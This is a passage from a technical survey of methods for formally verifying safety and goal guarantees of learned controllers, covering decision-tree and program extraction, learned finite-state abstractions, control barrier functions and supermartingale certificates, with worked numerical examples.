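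REVEL handles the specification "always avoid the unsafe states" but not general temporal logic. Neither REVEL nor Sun and Shoukry's weight projection can guarantee that the system reaches a goal, because a network can pass every invariant test without making progress toward it.

The designer must also supply a safe initial shield and a correct description of the worst-case dynamics. Anderson and colleagues built both by hand, using linear upper and lower bounds for functions such as sines. Like the other worst-case methods, REVEL cannot handle Gaussian noise.

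*Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) removed both requirements by learning the dynamics from data. Its method had far fewer violations on average than purely neural methods, but its guarantee is only probabilistic, and the first round of training has no protection.

### Extracting trees and programs after training

REVEL builds on methods that fully trained a network before searching for a verifiable controller. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a network and gives more weight to states where a wrong choice would lose more reward. For the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that played perfectly, while ordinary imitation needed 7,967 nodes.

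In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node decision tree won every test game, but the Z3 solver found a starting position from which the tree could miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position, so extracting the tree had introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues added one node to the tree and proved that the new version never loses.

The VIPER paper also verified a tree that balances a pole on a moving cart, but only for ten steps and with linearised dynamics. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) later trained new trees with VIPER's method and checked three of the best. All three passed for ten steps, but none could be proved safe for 200, and two had real failures within those 200 steps. One of these two failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so ordinary testing would almost certainly have missed the problem.

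In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) used counterexamples to build a program piece by piece. Their method fits a linear law to the network's behaviour around one starting state, then searches for a polynomial inequality that describes an invariant under that law. If some starting state lies outside the invariant, the method fits another law there. The finished program checks which invariant contains the current state and applies the matching law.

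Zhu and colleagues note that a proof for the program does not carry over to the network, so they use the program as a shield. In 1,000 simulated runs, a network balancing a pendulum failed 60 times without the shield and never with it. The shield intervened only 65 times. The program alone was also safe, but on all 15 benchmarks it took longer to bring the system to a steady state, in one case 3.5 times as long.

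Because the method needs no grid, it can handle many more state variables than a finite-state model. Synthesising a shield for a line of eight cars, with 16 state variables, took about 20 minutes. Higher-degree invariants interfere less with the network but are harder to find, and the search for a degree-8 invariant for the eight cars timed out after two hours.

### Verified programs since 2025

König and colleagues train decision trees directly by reinforcement learning, without a neural network. The verifier follows boxes or similar sets of states forward in time, splitting them wherever the tree changes the control input. If a set violates the specification, the method traces it back to earlier states and starts half of the next training episodes there. The verified tree is the controller that runs, so there is no projection error.

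This method can also prove that a controller reaches its goal. In the mountain-car task, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley within 200 steps. None of the original trees managed this from every starting position. After up to five rounds of training, 53 of 60 runs produced a tree that provably succeeds from all of them, and the average reward rose slightly. The same training without counterexamples succeeded in 46 runs. Eleven runs succeeded only with counterexamples and four only without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

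Balancing the pole was harder. The average number of steps proved safe rose from 64 to at least 93, but no tree reached 200, usually because the verifier ran out of memory. The average reward also fell, from 496 to 423. The proofs assume known dynamics without noise.

Language models can now propose the programs. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write and refine Python controllers for a simulated steel mill, which rolls a hot slab to a target thickness in several passes. For all 174 controllers, Z3 proved that the requested reduction in thickness is never negative, never exceeds the permitted maximum and never takes the slab below its target.

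These proofs cover only the controllers' outputs, not how the mill responds to them. The controller with the highest reward satisfied all three properties but exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times in 81 test cases, compared with four times for a simple hand-written controller.

It also stalled in five of 42 unfamiliar cases. In one, the slab still had to be thinned by 3.400015 mm, just over the permitted maximum of 3.4 mm, so the rule for the final pass did not apply. Another rule set a reduction of 0.5 mm, but the simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the same step repeated until time ran out. Siboni and colleagues point out that a one-line requirement to make progress would have exposed the fault.

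An early version of the verification software kept outdated values for code it could not translate. As a result, it produced invalid proofs for 63 controllers that the reduction never falls as the slab gets thicker. After Siboni and colleagues fixed the error, the software could not prove this property for any of the 174 controllers.

*BarrierBench* (2025) uses a language model to propose the proof as well. The model suggests a barrier certificate, sometimes with a controller, and a solver checks the result. As in *SemML*, a bad suggestion only wastes time, as long as the solver and its encoding of the problem are correct.

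## Projecting onto learned finite models when the dynamics are unknown

Most of the methods described so far need equations for the dynamics, or at least bounds on them. A designer who has only a simulator, or the robot itself, cannot calculate a transition table. Manganaris and colleagues go further, calling it unrealistic in most cases to assume that a discrete model can faithfully represent the environment. One response is to learn the finite-state model from interaction and measure its error on the same kind of data. The guarantee then depends on samples, so it holds only with a stated confidence.

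### Learning the cells, the transitions and the controller

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, start from a network already trained by reinforcement learning. They run it in the environment and use the recorded steps to train a variational autoencoder, which compresses data into short codes and reconstructs it from them. The encoder turns each state into a string of 9 to 16 bits, giving between 512 and 65,536 possible codes. States that share a code form a cell, whose shape is learned in training instead of set by a grid.

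Training also fits a small MDP on these codes, the latent MDP, with its own transition probabilities and rewards, and distils the original network into a simpler policy that chooses inputs based only on the code. To control the real system, the designer runs the encoder on the current state and applies the policy's choice for that code. If the inputs are continuous, training picks a few inputs per code for the policy to choose from, at most five in the experiments. A model checker such as PRISM can then analyse the distilled policy on the latent MDP.

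The designer still has to specify which states are goals or obstacles. Delgrange and colleagues copy these labels into reserved bits of the code, so no cell can straddle the edge of an obstacle.

The autoencoder often fails by giving nearly every state the same code, a problem called posterior collapse. In a cart-and-pole balancing task, one version ended up using only two codes. Delgrange and colleagues counter this by rewarding the use of many codes early in training and by replaying steps from rarely used codes more often.

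### The bound and the discount factor

Let $\phi(s)$ be the code of state s. The transition loss compares the real distribution over next codes, $\phi T$, with the latent MDP's distribution, $\bar{T}$:

$$L_P = \mathbb{E}_{s,u}\; d_{TV}\big(\phi T(\cdot \mid s,u),\; \bar{T}(\cdot \mid \phi(s),u)\big),$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance. The average runs over the states and inputs that occur in the long run when the distilled policy controls the real system. A second loss, $L_R$, is the average error in the reward.

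The theorem covers formulas of the form "reach the goal" and "stay in permitted states until the goal", but with discounting. If a run reaches the goal at step t, it counts as $\gamma^t$ instead of 1, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. Let V be the average of this quantity on the real system and $\bar{V}$ its counterpart on the latent MDP. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_s\,\big|V(s) - \bar{V}(\phi(s))\big| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

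The argument resembles the one for a grid with known dynamics. If e is the average difference on the left, one step adds a new error of at most $\gamma L_P$ and carries over the later error, discounted by $\gamma$. The states follow their long-run distribution, so the next state has the same distribution as the current one and the later error is also e on average. This gives $e \le \gamma L_P + \gamma e$, and solving for e gives the bound. For discounted rewards, the bound is $(L_R + \gamma K L_P)/(1-\gamma)$, where K limits how much the latent values vary.

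With $L_P = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is 0.09. If the latent MDP has an average value of 0.80, the real system's average is at least 0.71. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same loss gives a bound of 0.99, which guarantees nothing. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ has the same role here as the horizon H did earlier.

A lower discount factor tightens the bound but changes the objective. A robot that reaches its goal at step 16 scores 0.19 at $\gamma = 0.9$, compared with 0.85 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Discounting is cautious for goals, since the discounted value never exceeds the satisfaction probability, but it underestimates the probability of failure because late failures hardly count.

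The guarantee is also only an average over visited states. Delgrange and colleagues give a second bound for any two states with the same code, but it divides by the long-run probability of each state. In a continuous system, that probability is usually zero, which makes the bound infinite. Both results assume the system keeps returning to the same long-run behaviour, which holds if every run ends with a restart.

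### Estimating the loss from samples

Computing $L_P$ exactly would require the unknown kernel. Delgrange and colleagues instead run the distilled policy for N steps and record the probability that the latent MDP assigned to each code that actually came next:

$$\hat{L}_P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\Big[1 - \bar{T}\big(\phi(s_{t+1}) \mid \phi(s_t), u_t\big)\Big].$$

On average, this is at least $L_P$. By Hoeffding's inequality, $N \ge \ln(4/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ steps are enough for the estimate to lie within $\varepsilon$ of its average with probability at least $1-\delta$. Such a guarantee is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The probability $1-\delta$ refers to the random sampling, not to how often the controller succeeds.

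For the paper's settings of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.005$, the formula requires about 33,400 steps. Bounding the value to within 0.05 at $\gamma = 0.99$ requires the loss to be accurate to about 0.0005, which takes 8.8 million steps at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent samples, but consecutive steps of one run are correlated, so a careful designer would space the samples out or take them from separate runs.

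Randomness in the latent MDP also inflates the estimate, as Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge, and more data cannot correct this. If a code leads to two others with probability one half each, and the latent MDP has these probabilities exactly right, the true loss is zero. The estimate is 0.5, however, because the MDP assigns only half its probability to whichever code comes next. For the noisy robot on its original grid, the estimate for an exact transition table would be about 0.97, while the true loss would be below 0.09 if the robot were equally likely to be anywhere in its cell.

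Delgrange and colleagues tested the method on five standard control tasks, and the distilled policies eventually earned about as much reward as the original networks. The estimated transition losses mostly lay between 0.2 and 0.6. The paper describes these figures as upper bounds on the difference in value, but it omits the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this factor is 99, which puts most of the bounds between about 20 and 59. These bounds are uninformative because the difference cannot exceed 1.

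### The Wasserstein version

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, aimed to fix the posterior collapse, the slow training and the poor estimates of the dynamics. The first version minimised a substitute for the losses in the theorem, so training could succeed without making the bound small. The new version puts the theorem's losses into the training objective and measures them with the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another by moving probability. Another term in the objective pulls the long-run behaviour of the distilled policy towards that of the original network.

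The first version also predicted each bit of the next code independently. In an example from the 2023 paper, the first bit marks a goal and the second an unsafe state. The system moves to the goal state 100 with probability 1/2 and to the unsafe states 010 and 011 with probability 1/4 each. Predicting the bits independently gives the goal state a probability of only 3/16 and gives a total probability of 1/4 to codes that are both goal and unsafe, which the system never reaches. The new version predicts the bits one after another, each depending on those before it, so it can represent the correct probabilities.

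The table shows results for the same five tasks at $\gamma = 0.99$. The fifth column gives the bound calculated from the reported losses with the formula above. The last column gives the discounted probability of failure that Delgrange and colleagues computed on the latent MDP.

| Task | State variables | Codes | Transition loss | Bound on the value difference | Discounted failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
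| CartPole | 4 | 512 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 2 | 1,024 | 0.38 | 38 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 8,192 | 0.65 | 64 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 16,384 | 0.13 | 13 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8,192 | 0.54 | 53 | 0.035 |

None of these bounds supports the failure probabilities beside them. The models may still be much better than the bounds suggest, because the estimate is inflated and the theorem is conservative. Delgrange and colleagues found gaps of 0.04 to 4.3 between the discounted reward in the real environment and the latent MDP's prediction, where the possible range is −50 to 50 if rewards are scaled as the theorem assumes. However, these results come from simulation and measure reward rather than failure.

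Discounting also makes the failure probabilities look lower than they should. In Acrobot, a two-jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line, and in the standard version an episode times out after 500 steps. A controller that always timed out would have a discounted failure probability of only $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.007.

The distilled policies performed nearly as well as the original networks, and sometimes better, and distillation was up to ten times faster than before. Delgrange and colleagues suggest that giving similar states the same input removes some of the original network's erratic behaviour. Distilling networks that are very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots, remained laborious.

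The method also uses far fewer cells than a grid would. With eight state variables, a grid of 16,384 cells would have only three or four per axis. The limited guarantee covers the encoder and the distilled policy running together, not the original network.

In the 2023 experiments, Delgrange and colleagues checked only whether a run fails before it ends. In theory, they could check general LTL formulas by pairing the latent MDP with an automaton, as in the earlier recursion, but they did not test this.

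*Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) aims for a model with no error. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each group of bisimilar states. The paper proves that its training objective produces such a grouping, with each abstract step covering several real ones, if the model is expressive enough and training reaches the global optimum. The theorem does not quantify the error when training stops short of that optimum, as it normally does.

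### Combining learned policies under a synthesised plan

In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, Delgrange, Nowé, Pérez and other researchers later combined such policies under a high-level plan. The designer has a map of connected rooms but no model of what happens inside them. The task is to reach a target room while avoiding bad states. Reinforcement learning trains one policy for each exit of a room, directly on the latent codes, so there is no separate distillation step.

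The planner uses a small MDP with one state for each way of entering a room, regardless of the room's size. The states distinguish between entrances because the same policy can succeed from one door and fail from another. Each transition probability is the discounted probability that the chosen policy leaves through the intended exit. Multiplying these along a route gives the route's discounted probability, because i steps in one room and j in the next contribute $\gamma^i \gamma^j = \gamma^{i+j}$.

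The paper also extends the average bound to the start of a run. If a restart occurs at a fraction $\xi$ of all steps, the difference in value at the start is at most

$$\frac{L_P}{\xi\,(1-\gamma)}.$$

Since $1/\xi$ is the average episode length, this bound is larger for longer tasks. With a loss of 0.48, the lowest in the experiments, and episodes averaging only ten steps, the bound would be 480 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

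The plan also changes how often the robot enters a room in each state, so a loss measured during training may no longer apply. The first version of the paper (2024) accounts for this with a factor equal to the largest ratio between the entry probabilities in training and under the plan, raised to the power of the number of states. In a room of 20 by 20 squares, a mismatch of 1% gives a factor of 54 if the state is only the robot's position. Adding the position of one moving obstacle raises the number of states to 160,000 and the factor to a number with almost 700 digits.

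The experiments in that version used a grid of such rooms with patrolling adversaries. Four policies, one per direction, served every room. An ordinary network trained on the whole task learned to avoid adversaries but had trouble reaching the goal. The results for the planner, at $\gamma = 0.99$, were as follows:

| Rooms | Lives | Observed success rate | Predicted discounted value | Observed discounted value |
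|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| 5 × 5 | 3 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| 5 × 5 | 5 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| 7 × 7 | 7 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |

The success rates on the smaller maps are good evidence that the combination works for training. But the predictions are all too optimistic, by a factor of about 2 in the first row and more than 20 in the others. In the latent model, the robot apparently reaches the goal much sooner than it does in the environment. The published version of *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* adds a task with visual inputs, based on the video game Doom, and reports that predicted and observed values are close.

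*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that future agents should learn models that formal methods can analyse, and cites learned models with measurable error as a sign that this is feasible. In the experiments above, it was easier to measure the error than to make it small enough for a guarantee.

### Recurrent networks and hidden states

Sometimes the designer knows the dynamics but the controller cannot observe the full state. A robot in a maze may have a perfect map and still be unable to tell apart two corridors that look identical. The usual model is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which several states can produce the same observation. A good controller then needs memory, and a recurrent neural network provides it by carrying a list of numbers from one step to the next.

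Verifying a recurrent network directly is hard in general, but model checkers can efficiently analyse a controller with finitely many memory states (*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, 2023). Carr, Jansen and Topcu therefore extract a finite-memory controller from the network (*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, 2020). They insert a small autoencoder whose B middle neurons can each output only −1, 0 or 1, which leaves at most $3^B$ memory states. They then run the modified network and tabulate how the memory changes after each observation and input.

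Combining this table with the POMDP gives a finite Markov chain, and PRISM computes the probability that the chain satisfies the specification. The method accepts any LTL formula with a required probability, or a limit on the expected cost of reaching a goal. The result is exact, with no discount and no sampling error, but it requires a known POMDP with finitely many states. The result applies only to the extracted controller, not to the recurrent network.

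If the controller fails, the model checker identifies the critical combinations of state and memory. The method then looks at how random the controller's choices are there. Nearly random choices suggest that the network has not learned what to do, so it gets more training. Decisive but wrong choices suggest too little memory, so the method adds neurons to the autoencoder. (One passage in the paper gives the rule the other way round, but the worked example follows this version.)

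In that example, three states look the same, and the controller must reach a goal with probability at least 0.9. A memoryless controller that always moves up succeeds with probability 1/3. Its choices are deterministic, so the method adds a second memory state. The new controller alternates between up and down and meets the specification.

For retraining, Carr and colleagues generate example runs from the critical states using a policy with access to the full state. These examples can mislead the network. Because the policy has the robot's exact position, it goes straight to the goal, so the examples never include the search for a landmark that a robot without this information may need to make first.

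In the LTL experiments, a robot had to avoid fixed and moving obstacles until it reached a target. With 256 states, the extracted controller succeeded with probability 0.92 and took under three minutes to find. PRISM's POMDP solver reached 0.93 in 17 minutes but ran out of memory on all the larger versions. With 160,000 states, extraction reached 0.98 in a little over two hours.

The other experiments minimised the expected cost of reaching a goal. *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) had presented an earlier form of the method with a hand-designed memory structure. On a grid of 625 positions, that structure gave an expected cost of 531, compared with 35 for the extracted one. The 2020 paper states that its controllers come within 2% of the optimum, which is roughly true of the smallest problems. On a maze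 with 23 states and a grid with 25, however, the costs were 10% and 9% above those found by a conventional solver.

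## Constraining single actions and learning certificates instead of projecting the controller

A designer can keep the network instead of replacing it with a simpler controller, and either correct each control input it produces or train a second network whose values prove that the controller works. Neither approach needs a finite-state model.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function b is non-negative in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, the reverse of the sign convention for the barrier certificates described earlier. The controller must choose an input u that satisfies

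$$\dot b(x,u) + p\,b(x) \ge 0,$$

where $\dot b$ is the rate of change of b and p is a positive number, called a multiplier. Far from danger, b may fall quickly. At the boundary of the safe set it may not fall at all, so a system that starts safe stays safe.

Suppose a robot at distance $d$ from a wall moves towards it at speed $u$. With $b = d$, the condition becomes $u \le p\,d$. If $p = 1$ and the network proposes a speed of 1 at a distance of 0.4, the closest allowed speed is 0.4. At a distance of 2, the proposed speed of 1 is allowed. With $p = 5$, the robot could keep its speed of 1 until it was 0.2 from the wall.

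With several inputs and barriers, finding the closest allowed input is a quadratic program:

$$\min_u\ \tfrac12 u^\top Q u + F^\top u \quad \text{subject to the barrier conditions and } u_{\min} \le u \le u_{\max}.$$

If Q is the identity matrix, the solution is the allowed input closest to the network's proposal, $-F$. The program is quick to solve because the method assumes dynamics linear in the input, which makes every barrier condition linear in it too.

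BarrierNet puts this program at the end of the network and trains through it. Near the wall, the output is $p\,d$ regardless of the input the network computes before the program, so training there can only adjust $p$. Further away, the constraint has no effect and training adjusts the computed input. REVEL also checks every action, but it replaces a rejected one with an action from its shield instead of the closest allowed input.

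Many robots control their acceleration, which changes the distance to the wall only through the speed. The designer then applies the condition twice. If v is the speed towards the wall and u the acceleration, $\psi = p_1 d - v$ takes the place of b, and the constraint on the input is $\dot\psi + p_2\psi \ge 0$, or

$$u \le p_2(p_1 d - v) - p_1 v.$$

### Turning a formula into moving barriers

*Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the layer to signal temporal logic (STL). As Manganaris and colleagues explain, STL adapts LTL to real-valued signals in continuous time. Its propositions compare a function of the state with a threshold, and its operators have time intervals. A robustness score measures how far a run is from breaking or meeting a formula. If the goal is a disc of radius 1 and the robot comes within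 0.3 of the centre, "eventually reach the goal" has a robustness of 0.7. For two requirements joined by "and", the standard score is the lower of their two scores.

To make the robot arrive, the barrier has to move. Suppose it starts at position 0 on a line and must come within 1 unit of position 6 in the next 10 seconds. The goal's function is $h(x) = 1 - |x-6|$, which starts at −5. Liu and colleagues add a decreasing function of time to it, for example

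$$b(x,t) = h(x) + 5.5 - 0.6\,t.$$

Keeping $b$ non-negative confines the robot to an interval around position 6 that shrinks from 6.5 units on each side to 0.5. With $p = 1$, the condition at the start is $u \ge 0.1$, so the robot has to move even if the network's output would keep it still. Weight projection and REVEL cannot force progress in this way. Once the robot reaches the goal, the controller deletes the barrier.

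The "always" operator uses a barrier that tightens before its interval begins and stays in place until the interval ends. An obstacle that the robot already avoids at the start needs only a fixed barrier.

The method covers "eventually", "always" and "and", but not "until", "or" or nested operators such as "always eventually". Goals must be smooth and strictly convex, so the running example's square would need rounded sides. Tasks with several goals have further conditions to keep the moving regions compatible. But these conditions apply to two regions at a time, and three regions can overlap in pairs without all sharing a point.

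### When no action is allowed

The quadratic program may have no solution. Suppose the accelerating robot is 1 unit from the wall, moving towards it at speed 3, and can brake at a rate of at most 1. It needs 4.5 units to stop, so a collision is certain. Yet with $p_1 = 5$ and $p_2 = 7$, full braking initially satisfies the barrier condition. As the robot brakes, $p_1 d - v$ falls to zero within 0.15 seconds, and after that the program has no solution for any value of $p_2$.

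Liu and colleagues prove that the program has a solution as long as quantities like $p_1 d - v$ stay positive. As the example shows, this condition can hold at one moment and fail soon afterwards. Their guarantee for the whole formula therefore depends on the program remaining solvable throughout the run, which they encourage in training but do not enforce. One network sets the barriers' schedules from the starting position, another proposes inputs and a third adjusts the multipliers. Training rewards robustness on the task, keeping the program feasible by a margin and staying within the input limits.

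In the experiments, the program includes the input limits only while the networks are being initialised. Later training drops these limits and instead lowers the score when inputs exceed the robot's range. This makes the program easier to solve, but the solution may be an input the robot cannot carry out.

The main test used a simulated robot that controls its acceleration. It had to reach one region within 2 seconds and another between 2 and 5 seconds, and avoid two obstacles throughout. The best robustness during training was about 0.45 with fixed multipliers, 0.6 with varying ones and 0.7 when training also rewarded feasibility. Robustness remained positive throughout training with that reward, but the controller sometimes broke the input limits without it.

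With fixed multipliers, several of the ten sample runs passed through an obstacle despite the barrier meant to prevent this. One possible cause is that the controller updates its input only every 0.1 seconds, whereas the proof of the guarantee assumes continuous control. In the first wall example, $p = 20$ would set the robot's speed to 20 times its distance from the wall, and after 0.1 seconds the robot would be as far behind the wall as it had been in front. Liu and colleagues blame this effect for an untrained version's failure to reach the second region, and leave a solution to future work. All ten runs with varying multipliers succeeded, as did ten runs of a simulated wheeled robot.

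A designer could check in advance whether a task is feasible by computing the set of states from which the system can complete it. Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026) do this for STL tasks, including tasks with "until", in *Signal Temporal Logic Evaluation and Synthesis Using Deep Reachability Analysis*. They train a network to represent the set so that a robot can consult it quickly, but the network is only approximate, and its training data come from solving the problem on a grid. When several goals have no fixed order, the method also has to consider every possible order.

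### Supermartingales as proofs

A certificate is a function of the state whose properties prove that a controller meets its specification. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) presents certificates as a way to avoid the enormous number of states in finite models.

For noisy systems, the certificate is usually a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. One example is a gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game. If the gambler starts with 1 coin and cannot go into debt, the chance of ever holding 10 coins is at most 10%.

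Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, apply this idea to reaching a goal while avoiding danger. To guarantee success with probability at least p, they look for a continuous function V that meets four conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least $1/(1-p)$ in every unsafe state.
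- Outside the goal, wherever V is at most $1/(1-p)$, its expected next value is lower than its present value by at least some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$.

For $p = 0.9$, the robot can reach danger only if V rises from at most 1 to at least 10, which happens with probability at most 10%. The robot also cannot wander forever, because V would keep falling on average but cannot go below zero. It therefore reaches the goal with probability at least 90%.

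Suppose a robot starts at position 1 on a line, with the goal at 0 and danger at 3. Each step moves it one position towards the goal with probability 0.8 and one towards danger with probability 0.2. The values 0, 1, 4 and 10 for positions 0 to 3 form a valid certificate. From position 1 the expected next value is $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$, and from position 2 it is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 10 = 2.8$. The certificate proves a success probability of at least 90%. The true value is 95.2%, and better choices of V can prove any probability below that.

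This guarantee has no deadline. The smallest expected decrease in the example is 0.2, so the robot needs at most $1/0.2 = 5$ steps on average. This average only limits the chance that the robot is still travelling after 16 steps to 29%, so with a 16-step deadline the guarantee would fall from 90% to 61%. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) instead lets the certificate change over time, and notes that a fixed certificate needs a large network. *Scalable Synthesis of Time-Varying Stochastic Control Certificates via Sequential Optimization* (2026) finds such certificates and their controllers by solving a sequence of convex problems, without neural networks.

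### The learner and the verifier

Žikelić and colleagues represent both the controller and V as neural networks. A learner trains them to meet the conditions on a finite set of states, and a verifier then checks the conditions everywhere. If the check fails at some states, the verifier adds them to the training data and the loop repeats with a finer grid. If time runs out, the method returns "Unknown". Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2023) survey such methods in *A learner-verifier framework for neural network controllers and certificates of stochastic systems*.

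The verifier cannot test infinitely many states, so it tests grid points and demands a larger decrease there:

$$\mathbb{E}[V(x')] < V(x) - \tau K, \qquad K = L_V\big(L_f(L_\pi + 1) + 1\big).$$

Here $\tau$ is the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, and $L_V$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the controller. Unlike NNSynth's margin, $\tau K$ does not grow with the horizon.

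The number of grid points grows with the required probability. For a 90% guarantee, V must rise from 1 to 10 between the start and the obstacle. If they are 3 units apart, $L_V$ is at least 3, and if the other two constants are 1, K is at least 9. V cannot fall by more than 1 from a starting state, so $\tau$ must be below 0.11. A 99% guarantee requires V to reach 100, which lowers the limit on $\tau$ to 0.01 and multiplies the number of grid points in two dimensions by about 120.

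Starting from well-trained controllers, Žikelić and colleagues verified success probabilities of up to 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for a pendulum and 90.4% for a collision-avoidance task. When they started from poorly trained controllers and kept them fixed, the method found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When the method could also change the controller, it verified 96.7% on the two-dimensional system and 80.9% on collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. Joint training clearly helps, but the results may vary considerably between runs, since the poorly trained start gave a better guarantee on the two-dimensional system than the well-trained one.

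Some newer methods build verification into training. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) compute the training loss from whole sets of states instead of samples. A loss of zero then proves the certificate valid, with no separate verification step. Their method covers only safety and assumes dynamics without noise.

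### Certificates for general temporal specifications

Returning to the kitchen again and again is a more complex task than reaching a goal once. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (2024) introduced the first supermartingale certificate for all omega-regular specifications, which include LTL. It translates the formula into an automaton whose acceptance condition consists of pairs of state sets (A, B). For each pair, a run that visits A infinitely often must also visit B infinitely often.

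*A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for $\omega$-Regular Verification* (2025) gives the condition for one pair. The certificate r is never negative, and its expected next value satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x')] \le r(x) - \varepsilon\,\mathbf{1}_{A\setminus B}(x) + M\,\mathbf{1}_B(x),$$

where $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 inside the set and 0 outside, and $\varepsilon$ and M are positive constants. For the kitchen task, B is the kitchen and A is everywhere else. The certificate could be the expected number of steps to the kitchen, which falls by one per step outside and may rise again when the robot is in the kitchen. Since r cannot fall forever, the robot must keep returning.

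This proves that the specification holds with probability 1, which a noisy robot usually can't achieve. Abate lists newer certificates that bound the probability, but calls for more work on them for general specifications. In the 2024 method, the designer chooses the form of the certificates' formulas and a solver finds the constants. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) explores a link between certificates and the value functions of reinforcement learning.

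### The dimensions reached by 2026

Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) extended full guarantees to five state variables for noisy systems in continuous time in *Training with Hard Constraints*. They divide the state space into cells and train until every condition holds throughout every cell. Certification took 71 minutes with four variables and 32 hours with five. An earlier method ran out of memory at three. When they trained the controller together with the certificate, they reached three variables. The hardest case, a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, took 23 hours for a guarantee of 95%.

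They also certified a ten-variable system in 94 seconds by checking a million random states. With very high confidence, the conditions hold except in a region with at most 0.013% probability under the sampling distribution. If the sampling is uniform, that region also takes up at most 0.013% of the volume. But in ten dimensions, a cube of that size has sides 41% as long as those of the whole space. If the conditions fail in such a region, the bound on success no longer follows.

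Far larger systems can be certified if they have special structure. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. The method needs only a simulator, but the dynamics must be monotone, meaning that raising any state variable or input never lowers a later state. The unsafe set must also be upper-closed, meaning that raising any variable of an unsafe state leaves it unsafe. Traffic jams meet this second condition because adding cars to a blocked road does not unblock it. The robot's obstacle does not meet it, because raising a position coordinate can take the robot past the obstacle to safe floor.

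Without such structure, verification remains the bottleneck. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) speeds it up with graphics processors but finds that the computation still grows rapidly with the number of state variables.

### Choosing between the approaches

| | Finite-state projection | Action projection with BarrierNet | Learned certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
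| Specifications | LTL over a bounded horizon | Timed "eventually" and "always", joined by "and" | Mostly safety and reach-avoid; all of LTL with hand-chosen formulas |
| Dynamics | A known or learned stochastic kernel | Known equations, linear in the input, without noise | Usually known equations and noise; a simulator is enough for monotone systems |
| Scale | Exponential growth; up to seven variables in AMYTISS's car model | No grid; four variables in the experiments | Five variables with noise and a full guarantee; thousands for monotone systems |
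| Work at each step | A table lookup | Several networks and a quadratic program | One network |
| Typical failure | A low probability or a margin that is too large | No allowed input, or one the robot cannot carry out | No certificate before time runs out |

Finite-state projection is the natural choice for the running example because the robot has only two state variables and the backward recursion can handle its deadline. BarrierNet's guarantee does not cover Gaussian noise. A certificate could handle the noise, but it would have to vary with time to give a useful guarantee over 16 steps.

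Action projection becomes more attractive when there are more state variables and little noise, because it needs no grid. Its guarantee covers the network and the optimisation layer together, so the robot must run both. A certificate applies to the controller network alone, and the designer can discard the certificate after verification. Certificates therefore suit a robot with little computing power, provided the verifier can finish beforehand.

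The approaches also differ in how much a designer learns from a failure. A finite-state model gives a success probability for every cell, which shows where the controller is weak on that model. A failed certificate identifies states where the proof fails, but the controller may still work there. With action projection, the designer may not discover a problem until the robot is moving and the optimization program has no solution, so the designer also needs a fallback such as an emergency stop.

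## What the guarantee costs in performance

A controller can meet its specification and still waste energy or take a slow route. Sun and Shoukry therefore state NNSynth's task as a constrained minimisation:

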